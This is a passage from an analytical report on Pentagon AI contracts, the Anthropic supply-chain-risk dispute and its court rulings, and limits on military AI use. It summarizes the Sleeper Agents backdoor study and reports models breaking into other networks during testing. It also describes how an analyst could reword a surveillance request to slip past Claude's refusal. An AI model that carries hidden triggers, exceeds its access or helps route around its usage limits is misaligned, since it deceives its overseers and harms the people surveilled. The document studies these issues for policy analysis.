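The later records are incomplete. By 31 March 2026, the Pentagon's commitment to OpenAI had risen by one dollar to $1,999,999. The same record shows that the agreement's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027, so the dollar may have been a token payment for the extension. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* shows $2 million for AIQ Phase as of August 2025, and HigherGov lists the same sum for Anthropic on that date. Neither record would show later payments. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's "$200 million contract" had ended, but the confirmed commitment was about a hundredth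 of that.

$2 million seems unlikely to cover OpenAI's work, which expanded considerably in early 2026. The government may be paying for the rest from other accounts, including classified ones that a public database would leave out, or OpenAI may be paying much of the cost itself. The developers also have smaller military contracts that attract less attention. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million when it signed, according to HigherGov. That is more than the Pentagon is known to have committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

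### What the companies promised and what they receive

Biddle reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to the contracts, which The Intercept obtained with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Pentagon described the first award more narrowly. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would prototype "agentic workflows", which the publication likened to virtual personal assistants for mundane tasks.

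Much of the remaining work involves sharing knowledge. The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how other customers use AI and where the technology is heading. They would comment on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI, and Google's agreement refers to helping "inform" the department's strategy. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use the technology. Some of these briefings would be classified.

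Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what to do at each stage. An exercise might begin with an AI system that gives two headquarters conflicting accounts of the same attack. The companies would also hold sessions to forecast the risks of future models and think up ways an enemy could exploit them or an accident could happen.

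In return, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with the Pentagon's plans for using AI. They may also receive benchmark datasets, which are test problems that measure how well a model does a particular job. One might contain 1,000 real supply requests with the correct response to each. A developer could run its model on them, see where it fails and improve it. The contracts describe this as "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

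This information could be worth more to a developer than the $2 million. Commercial customers can't supply realistic military test problems, and a company that has seen the department's plans knows what the department is likely to buy next. Sharing the tests also helps the Pentagon, because developers can fix the failures the tests reveal. But it makes the tests less useful for comparing models, because a developer can tune a model to do well on problems it has seen. The Pentagon would need to withhold a second set that no company has used.

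The agreements grew through amendments, which add or change tasks without a new contract. Later versions include extra deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 extended its work to classified networks and provided for company engineers to work inside the military. Their postings could include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. An engineer there could fix a fault while officers were using the system, instead of waiting for a report to pass security review.

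The released documents may differ from what the parties signed. One version of an earlier OpenAI amendment contains a disputed clause on how often the model may refuse requests. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this version was final but later said it was not, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The Intercept had requested only final documents and was still waiting for the correct one when it published the story in September.

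### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) has six in its headline because Google's deal had been reported earlier that week. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

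The announcement did not make clear which products the agreements cover (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The table lists each company's most likely contribution, based on what the company sells.

| Company | Likely contribution | Party to a 2025 agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models, the basis of ChatGPT | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models, and possibly cloud services | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok models | Yes, through xAI |
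| Reflection | Open-source models, which the Pentagon could run and modify itself | No |
| Nvidia | Open-source models and tools for building AI software, and possibly chips | No |
| Microsoft | Classified cloud services and AI software | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Classified cloud services, including machines to run other companies' models | No |

The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, but DISA's published guide does not list a Level 7. Martin interprets both levels as covering information up to Secret. Level 6 already covers information up to Secret, so Level 7 probably refers to something more sensitive.

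The Pentagon says it wants several suppliers to avoid "vendor lock", or depending on one company because switching would be too slow or expensive. For example, if models from OpenAI and Reflection can both run on Amazon's classified cloud, the department can replace either without moving its data. It would still depend on Amazon, though, and on Nvidia for most of the chips.

The relationship between these deals and the prototypes is less clear. Biddle writes that the 2025 prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. OpenAI's deal has a clear legal link, because it amended the company's prototype agreement in February. OpenAI's models could therefore enter military use without a production contract, and without the notice to Congress that a production award above $100 million would require. Four of the seven companies had no 2025 agreement to amend, so the Pentagon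 must have used another arrangement for them. Neither Martin nor the Washington Examiner gives a value for any of the seven deals.

Expanding a prototype agreement by amendment is convenient when a model improves every few months, because a prototype would be out of date before officials finished a long production competition. It also makes a trial harder to distinguish from normal use. According to GAO, the Pentagon decides after a successful prototype whether to buy on a larger scale and under which rules. If officials can keep expanding the prototype agreement, they may never have to make that decision openly.

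### What users have found

The Pentagon has far more users on GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, than it is likely to have on the classified networks. It said in May that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal in its first five months, about 43 per cent of the 3 million it intended to reach. That figure does not distinguish people who tried the portal once from daily users.

The department also said that GenAI.mil had cut "many tasks from months to days". As Martin reports it, the claim includes no examples of these tasks and no explanation of how the time saved was measured. Much of a task that takes months is usually spent waiting for other people, and drafting a report faster, as a staff officer may well do with a chatbot, does not shorten that wait.

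ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August. The portal's version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot with saved instructions and documents. Vincent reports that, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work, staff can use it for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. A unit could save the travel rules in a shared custom GPT so that each traveller doesn't have to explain them again.

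These are useful office tools, but most fall short of the agents that the CDAO set out to prototype in 2025. Pentagon officials said that more features would follow. By the department's count, staff had deployed thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by May, presumably with Google's tools, since Gemini was then the only model on the portal. This seems to conflict with the complaint by the official who preferred Claude that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents. The official may have been describing an earlier version or wanted agents that could operate other military software.

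There is even less public evidence from users of the classified systems. Emil Michael claims that Maven's users prefer the newer OpenAI models to Anthropic's, which conflicts with the GenAI.mil user's high opinion of Claude, but the two comparisons involve different software and probably different versions of the models. The complaint about GenAI.mil is more specific than the Pentagon's praise, but it comes from one person. A fair test would give matched groups of staff the same tasks with and without the tools, then compare their speed and errors.

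### The dispute over developers as advisers

The contracts justify the companies' advisory role on the grounds that developers know what upcoming models will be able to do. A developer tests a new model for months before releasing it and may discover, for example, that it can find software flaws its predecessor missed. If the Pentagon learns this only on the day of release, its enemies learn it at the same time. The contracts say that the companies' forecasts can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of upcoming models.

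Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that developers are fit for this role. Khlaaf told Biddle that their risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise dangers that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. The prospect of an arms race is also a reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf wants independent experts to assess the risks, and thinks it is undemocratic for companies to make judgements that lives may depend on.

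Khlaaf also points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. These disclosures are good evidence that the developers do not fully control their systems. But they also support the Pentagon's case for talking to the developers, because a military customer would want to hear about such a failure early, and the developer is often the first to know. And they weaken Khlaaf's dismissal of the more dramatic forecasts, some of which warned of AI systems acting in ways their makers did not intend.

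The conflict of interest is more serious when the companies advise the Pentagon on what to do. All four agreed to comment on its plans for adopting frontier AI, to help it deliver and expand the technology. A company that sells AI is unlikely to advise its customer to buy less of it or to wait. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues more broadly that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees technology they profit from.

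Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge research fellow, told Biddle that the contracts show the labs are far more closely involved in the Pentagon's AI work than outsiders had understood, which casts doubt on the limits they say they place on it. Close involvement does not prove that the limits are meaningless. A company with engineers on site is better placed to notice a breach, although those engineers also have a reason to keep the customer happy.

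Ordinary procurement rules partly address this problem by requiring officials to look for "organisational conflicts of interest", such as a company helping to write the requirements for a contract it then hopes to win. Officials may have to bar the company from bidding or find another adviser. Other transaction agreements are exempt from those rules, so the protection applies only if an official writes it into the agreement. Federal procurement ethics rules do apply to these agreements, but they mainly prohibit leaking or obtaining secret bid information. Biddle's account mentions no conflict-of-interest clause in the four agreements, though the redactions could hide one.

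The Pentagon could require AI companies to report new capabilities and test failures, then have its own staff or an outside laboratory repeat the important tests and recommend safeguards. This would keep most of the benefit of the companies' foresight without letting them judge their own products. However, the government finds it hard to hire the specialists this would require, and the testers would still need the developers' help to access unreleased models. The department's next step seems to be away from independent testing. According to OpenAI, the department plans a working group of leaders from the AI labs, the cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI's description of the membership does not include independent testers.

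## Who controls how the military uses what it buys

The AI companies that advise the Pentagon also attach conditions to their products. A supplier's power to enforce those conditions depends on which part of the system it provides and where the system runs. The owner of a rented machine, the cloud company that hosts a model and the model's developer each have some control, but none can monitor everything a military user does.

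### What each supplier can see and stop

| | Owner of rented machines | Cloud company hosting a model | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Power use, faults and the volume of network traffic | Which accounts use which services, and how much; the contents only if the contract and the encryption allow it | On a closed network, nothing, unless it has software or cleared staff there |
| Refuse | A lease, or its renewal | An order, or a type of use that its terms forbid | A licence, or a type of request that it has trained the model to turn down |
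| Change | The hardware | The software around the model, and the versions on offer | The next version of the model |
| Withdraw | The machines, after any notice period | An account or a single service | Future versions and support; a copy already delivered keeps working |

The owner of the machines has the least selective control. Under its existing leases, SpaceX could shut down everything a customer runs at Colossus with 90 days' notice, but it couldn't forbid one task while allowing the rest, because it doesn't see the tasks. A cloud company can be more selective, for example by switching off a customer's AI services while leaving its storage on.

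A developer decides what its model learns, but evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon suggests that the developer's control can largely end on delivery. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change Claude, it had to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included a tool that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

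OpenAI expects to see more than this, through the classifiers it runs in the Pentagon's cloud and its engineers on site. Anthropic may also have had about half a dozen engineers working inside the NSA, according to a report that Ferreira (2026) relayed in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

### One request on two systems

Suppose a military intelligence office buys a year of phone location records covering a city with a million adults and wants AI to write a one-page profile of each person, covering home, workplace, regular companions and habits. Apps collect such records, and data brokers sell them, usually with a code number in place of a name. The code does little to hide who the person is, because a phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress told The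 Spokesman-Review that location data can reveal political beliefs, health problems and meetings with a lawyer or reporter.

Generating a million profiles of 1,000 tokens each would take one GPU about 278 hours at the speed assumed earlier in this reference, and would cost around $3,200 at the rate Google pays SpaceX. Reading the records would add to the cost, though ordinary software could do most of the sorting first. A police force would need thousands of human analysts to produce the same profiles.

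The office's lawyers might well approve. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the decision covered data it bought. Its analysts had searched Americans' location records for five investigations in the previous two and a half years.

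On bare machines, the office would run an openly available model. The machines' owner would see one 72-GPU cabinet running at high load for about four hours, which would look like any other job. If the model refused, the office's engineers could retrain it or choose another. The lease might forbid mass surveillance, but the owner would have no practical way to notice a breach.

If the office used Claude Gov under its 2025 terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, Claude might refuse a request that stated the purpose plainly. But the analyst could ask for a program that groups coordinates by each device's overnight location, a request that a delivery company might also make. The district court described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI's classifiers might do better, although each request could still look innocent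 on its own.

The restricted model therefore matters mainly before anyone uses it, because the office's lawyers would have to advise that the contract forbids the project, and most officials will not knowingly break a contract. A clause permitting any lawful use removes that obstacle, since the lawyers have already decided that the project is lawful.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

Cloud companies sometimes act against a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

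The company said it did not read the customer's files. It searched its own invoices, emails and other business records, and found support for parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but it did not end all its work for the ministry.

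The case shows that a cloud company can withdraw one service without disrupting the customer's other services, but also that it may know little about how the customer uses them. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking the company's terms, and Microsoft acted only after journalists told it where to look. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre and was planning to use Amazon's cloud.

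A supplier would find it harder to do the same to the Pentagon. Only cleared employees would see the records of a Secret cloud, and anyone who leaked them to a journalist could go to prison. Israel's defence ministry also had no power to stop American customers from doing business with Microsoft, whereas the Pentagon tried to use that power against Anthropic.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

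US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for them, allowing work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

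The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic explained its two limits in a public statement. It accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and called them vital to defence. It objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision, because it thought current models were too unreliable. On surveillance, it argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of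 anyone's life.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on the 26th.

The last disagreement was over commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records, a narrower issue than the public argument suggested. Techdirt quotes New York Times reporting that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of this data. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. The talks broke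 down over almost exactly the kind of project the hypothetical intelligence office has in mind.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws, each with its own route for a challenge.

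### Two laws and two rulings

Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a supply chain risk, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product, so as to disrupt or manipulate its use |
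| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to shun the company.

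The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, that the First Amendment does not prevent this, and that the Pentagon had given the company a fair hearing afterwards.

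Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its systems under the section 4713 designation alone. Lin's ruling still protects the company from the ban on unrelated business with military contractors and from the orders many civilian agencies issued to carry out the president's directive.

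On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) calls a rehearing likely, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on executive power.

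### How well the arguments hold up

The Pentagon's case is that accountable officials should decide how the military uses what it buys. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain a defence secretary, but Amodei is not elected. A commander also needs to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. On this view, an officer should not have to telephone a software company when drones are minutes from a base. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming essential to military work and then reserving control over lawful uses.

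That is a good reason to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Calling the company a security risk requires more justification, and the evidence for it is thin. The refusals that the government's lawyers cited in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation was based on a question that one unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

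During the May hearing, Katsas called AI models unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other such model.

The government's lawyers eventually made a more serious technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly train a future version to misbehave and that testing might not catch it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study led by Anthropic researchers, describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any developer could do the same, and the Pentagon could protect itself by keeping the version it had already tested. To single out Anthropic,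 the government had to argue that the company was less trustworthy than its rivals, and it relied largely on the company's public statements.

Anthropic's two limits need separate defences. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails and has a duty to tell the Pentagon, just as a missile maker would have a duty to tell a customer that its guidance system failed in heavy rain. But the Pentagon can then run its own tests and decide whether to accept the risk, so the reliability argument supports full disclosure better than it supports a permanent ban.

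The surveillance limit depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic thinks the law permits too much surveillance, which is a political judgement that Congress would normally make. The company can reply that it was only declining to sell, as any business may. That reply is convincing when the customer has other suppliers. It was less convincing in February, because the Pentagon was relying on a single model, which Michael admitted to Vincent was a mistake.

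The two courts also disagree about motive. The evidence looks much more like pressure in a negotiation than fear of sabotage. Michael's risk memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage would hardly have been so keen to sign. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's newest model in April while the department's lawyers were calling the company a danger. The D.C. Circuit's reading does have some support, because the demand for any lawful use was new, so Anthropic's refusal was new too.

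Even so, Anthropic could lose again. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's function, and a court that reads those words broadly would not need to find hostile intent. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. If the broad reading stands, a supplier that trains its model to refuse even one lawful use the Pentagon might want could be at risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

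### What OpenAI, Google and the NSA accepted

The companies that signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026 all accepted "any lawful use", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But their terms differ. The table compares the publicly known terms of two of those companies with the contract that Anthropic and the NSA were completing at the time.

| | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Google and the Pentagon | Anthropic and the NSA (planned) |
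|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | All lawful purposes | All lawful use | No such clause |
| Americans' data | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | Google opposes domestic mass surveillance, but critics say the wording does not bind the Pentagon | No use on Americans' data |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Google opposes them without "appropriate human oversight"; critics make the same objection | Not reported |
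| Safety controls | OpenAI says it has "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not reported |

OpenAI signed its deal the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and revised it within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Techdirt pointed out that the NSA would not consider any of its surveillance unconstrained, because all of it follows rules. The first version also did not cover data that anyone can buy. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting such data in bulk and the Pentagon had refused.

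OpenAI then obtained an amendment that explicitly mentions "commercially acquired" information, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in March. OpenAI thus seems to have won much of what the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a few days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed at the same time that the deal excluded the NSA.

The word "deliberate" could still matter a lot. If the intelligence office said it needed everyone's records to spot unusual movements by foreign spies in the city, it could argue that it was tracking foreigners deliberately and Americans only by accident. OpenAI could disagree, but the published wording does not specify who would settle the dispute.

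Google has less control. Google researcher Alex Turner complained that the company "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The Information, which first described the deal, reported that Google must adjust its safety settings on request. If that is accurate, Google could not use its own filters to enforce its stated principles against the Pentagon's wishes.

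The planned NSA contract went furthest in limiting how the government could use the technology. Officials told The New York Times in May that it would keep Anthropic's models away from Americans' data, and that the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The agencies would give up little, because the NSA and CIA already may not gather intelligence inside the United States and face tight restrictions on collecting information about Americans abroad.

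What the ban covers depends on how the contract defines "Americans' data." If a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the NSA may lawfully intercept the message, which then contains an American's words. A strict ban would require the agency to remove such messages before Claude read anything, and the agency might need another AI model to find them. A loose ban would cover only searches aimed at Americans. Because the contract is classified, the public may never learn which version the two sides chose.

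The NSA contract also weakens the Pentagon's claim that no supplier can be allowed to restrict lawful use. Signals intelligence is as sensitive as most military work, and NSA officials were comfortable with a limit. The Pentagon has a wider range of missions and more reason to want flexibility, but its dispute with Anthropic seems to have been as much about who sets the rules as about any use it planned.

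### The "minimal refusal rates" text

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a military customer will run into those refusals more often than most customers. A version of OpenAI's prototype contract that the Pentagon released to The Intercept describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". It lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's deliverables.

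OpenAI says it never agreed to this. According to its spokesperson Nate Evans, the text was an early draft by the department, OpenAI rejected the phrase, and the signed contract leaves it out. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation. A separate paper signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of that amendment, but not which wording it contained. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

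On this evidence, the Pentagon wanted the clause and OpenAI probably did not sign it. Releasing the final text would settle the matter.

A "minimal refusal rate" could be sensible or alarming, depending on which requests the model stops refusing. Suppose an Army medical unit asks 1,000 proper questions about treating nerve-agent casualties, and the model refuses 80 because they mention a chemical weapon. Cutting that number to five would make the model more useful without making it more dangerous. But a model that also stopped refusing improper requests would have a minimal refusal rate too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute suspects that the phrase means few or no safeguards. A better clause would set separate targets for wrongly refused requests and for forbidden requests that the model carries out.

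### Contracts in place of law

A contract gives rights to the parties who sign it. If the Pentagon broke its promise to OpenAI, the million people in the location database could not sue over the breach, and most would never know about it. OpenAI could sue or end the contract, but it would first have to discover the breach on a network that few of its employees can see.

A supplier would also have to be willing to fight the government to enforce its terms. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The risk of such losses could strongly discourage other suppliers from enforcing their terms. If judges rehear the case, their decision will partly determine how effective such terms are.

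The parties can also rewrite a contract whenever they both agree. OpenAI's revision made its terms stricter, but a later one could quietly loosen them. Such changes are hard to follow because the NSA contract is classified and the released parts of OpenAI's are heavily redacted. Members of the intelligence committees can ask to see more, but they can't discuss most of it in public.

The biggest weakness of contract limits is that each contract covers only one supplier's product. An office that found OpenAI's terms inconvenient could instead use an open model on rented machines. A law requiring a warrant for Americans' location data would apply to both systems, whether or not the supplier agreed with it.

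In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it.

The main rule on weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Congress has gone a little further on nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use them.

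In April 2026 Congress was still far from passing wider limits on military AI, Axios reported, though advocates hoped to add some to the annual defence policy bill. The Senate's intelligence bill would require labels on AI output used in lethal targeting, so officers would know where a recommendation came from, but it would not restrict their decisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least five seconds to consider an attack proposed by an AI weapon. One officer could still approve 720 attacks an hour, which is too fast for careful judgement. Five seconds might be too long to wait when responding to an incoming missile, so a workable law would have to treat missile defence differently from attacks on people.

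Laws are hard to enforce on secret programmes because courts seldom hear about them, so enforcement falls mainly to inspectors general and congressional committees. Congress also works slowly, while developers release new models every few months. Contracts can fill part of the gap. OpenAI says that its agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when they signed it, even if the government later relaxes them. That protection would cover only OpenAI's models and would depend on OpenAI's willingness to insist on it.

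## What happens to rented computing power in a war or a shortage

Contract terms also affect whether a military customer can still use the machines it rents when it needs them most. Other customers may want the same chips, the supplier or its power plant may stop delivering, or an enemy may attack the data center. Suppose the Pentagon leases 20,000 GPUs, the number estimated earlier for 100,000 users of AI agents. They would cost about $2 billion a year at the rate Google pays SpaceX. Suppose also that a war doubles the number it needs.

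### Competition for the same chips

The lease protects the first 20,000 GPUs because the supplier has already set them aside. A clause promising 20,000 more on demand offers less protection, because a supplier with no idle machines would have to take chips from someone else and might prefer to pay the penalty for breaking the promise. The Pentagon could lease the second 20,000 in advance, but that would cost another $2 billion a year for chips that might sit idle.

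The government could also get ahead of other customers by using the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers. One lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, and the government uses it regularly, including for software and IT services. The other, which is largely untested, lets the president control how companies distribute goods and services and force them to accept contracts.

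An agency uses the first power by placing a "rated order". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an order rated DO takes priority over all unrated work, and one rated DX takes priority over DO orders too. A DX rating needs the defence secretary's explicit approval, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. With a few exceptions, the supplier must accept a rated order and cannot refuse it because of earlier promises to unrated customers. The supplier also may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though it may have to answer some emergency orders within six hours.

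Suppose the Pentagon sends SpaceX a DO order for 20,000 GPUs at Colossus, to be ready on 1 June. If every chip is already in use, SpaceX may have to displace a customer such as Google, and the act protects it from damages for doing so. This would still be open to argument, because the examples in the regulations are goods such as radar sets and navigation systems, which give little guidance on removing a customer partway through a rental contract.

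Rated orders very probably apply to computing services. The US Code (2021) defines "services" to include any effort needed for "national defense programs and activities", which easily covers running a model for the military. The regulations exclude certain communications services, so a supplier might dispute an order for a network connection, but it could hardly use that exclusion to dispute an order for GPUs.

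SpaceX would have a better case for keeping the chips it uses itself. A company may refuse a rated order for something it provides only for its own use if it has sold none in the past two years. Once it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold. Anthropic and Google together rent about 435,000 of the roughly 770,000 GPUs that the two Colossus sites had in May 2026. It seems that, because it rents these out, SpaceX would have to accept rated orders for at least that many GPUs but could refuse them for the rest unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

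A company may also refuse to provide a service that it does not perform, which might include hosting Secret data. A rated order can't create an accredited building or the Grace Blackwell chips that the classified clouds lacked. Amazon must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill a rated order, but the regulations restrict this for equipment and plant expansion, so it would probably need special permission to get chips from Nvidia ahead of other customers.

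The rating also matters less on a classified cloud than in a commercial data centre. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's guidance, all acquisitions must carry a DO or DX rating, so most military customers on a classified cloud presumably have DO orders already. When orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earliest required delivery date goes first.

Congress may soon let these powers lapse, as it did in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the act from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

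*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for five years but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could still declare an emergency over a war, but an ordinary peacetime chip shortage would be harder to fit into those categories.

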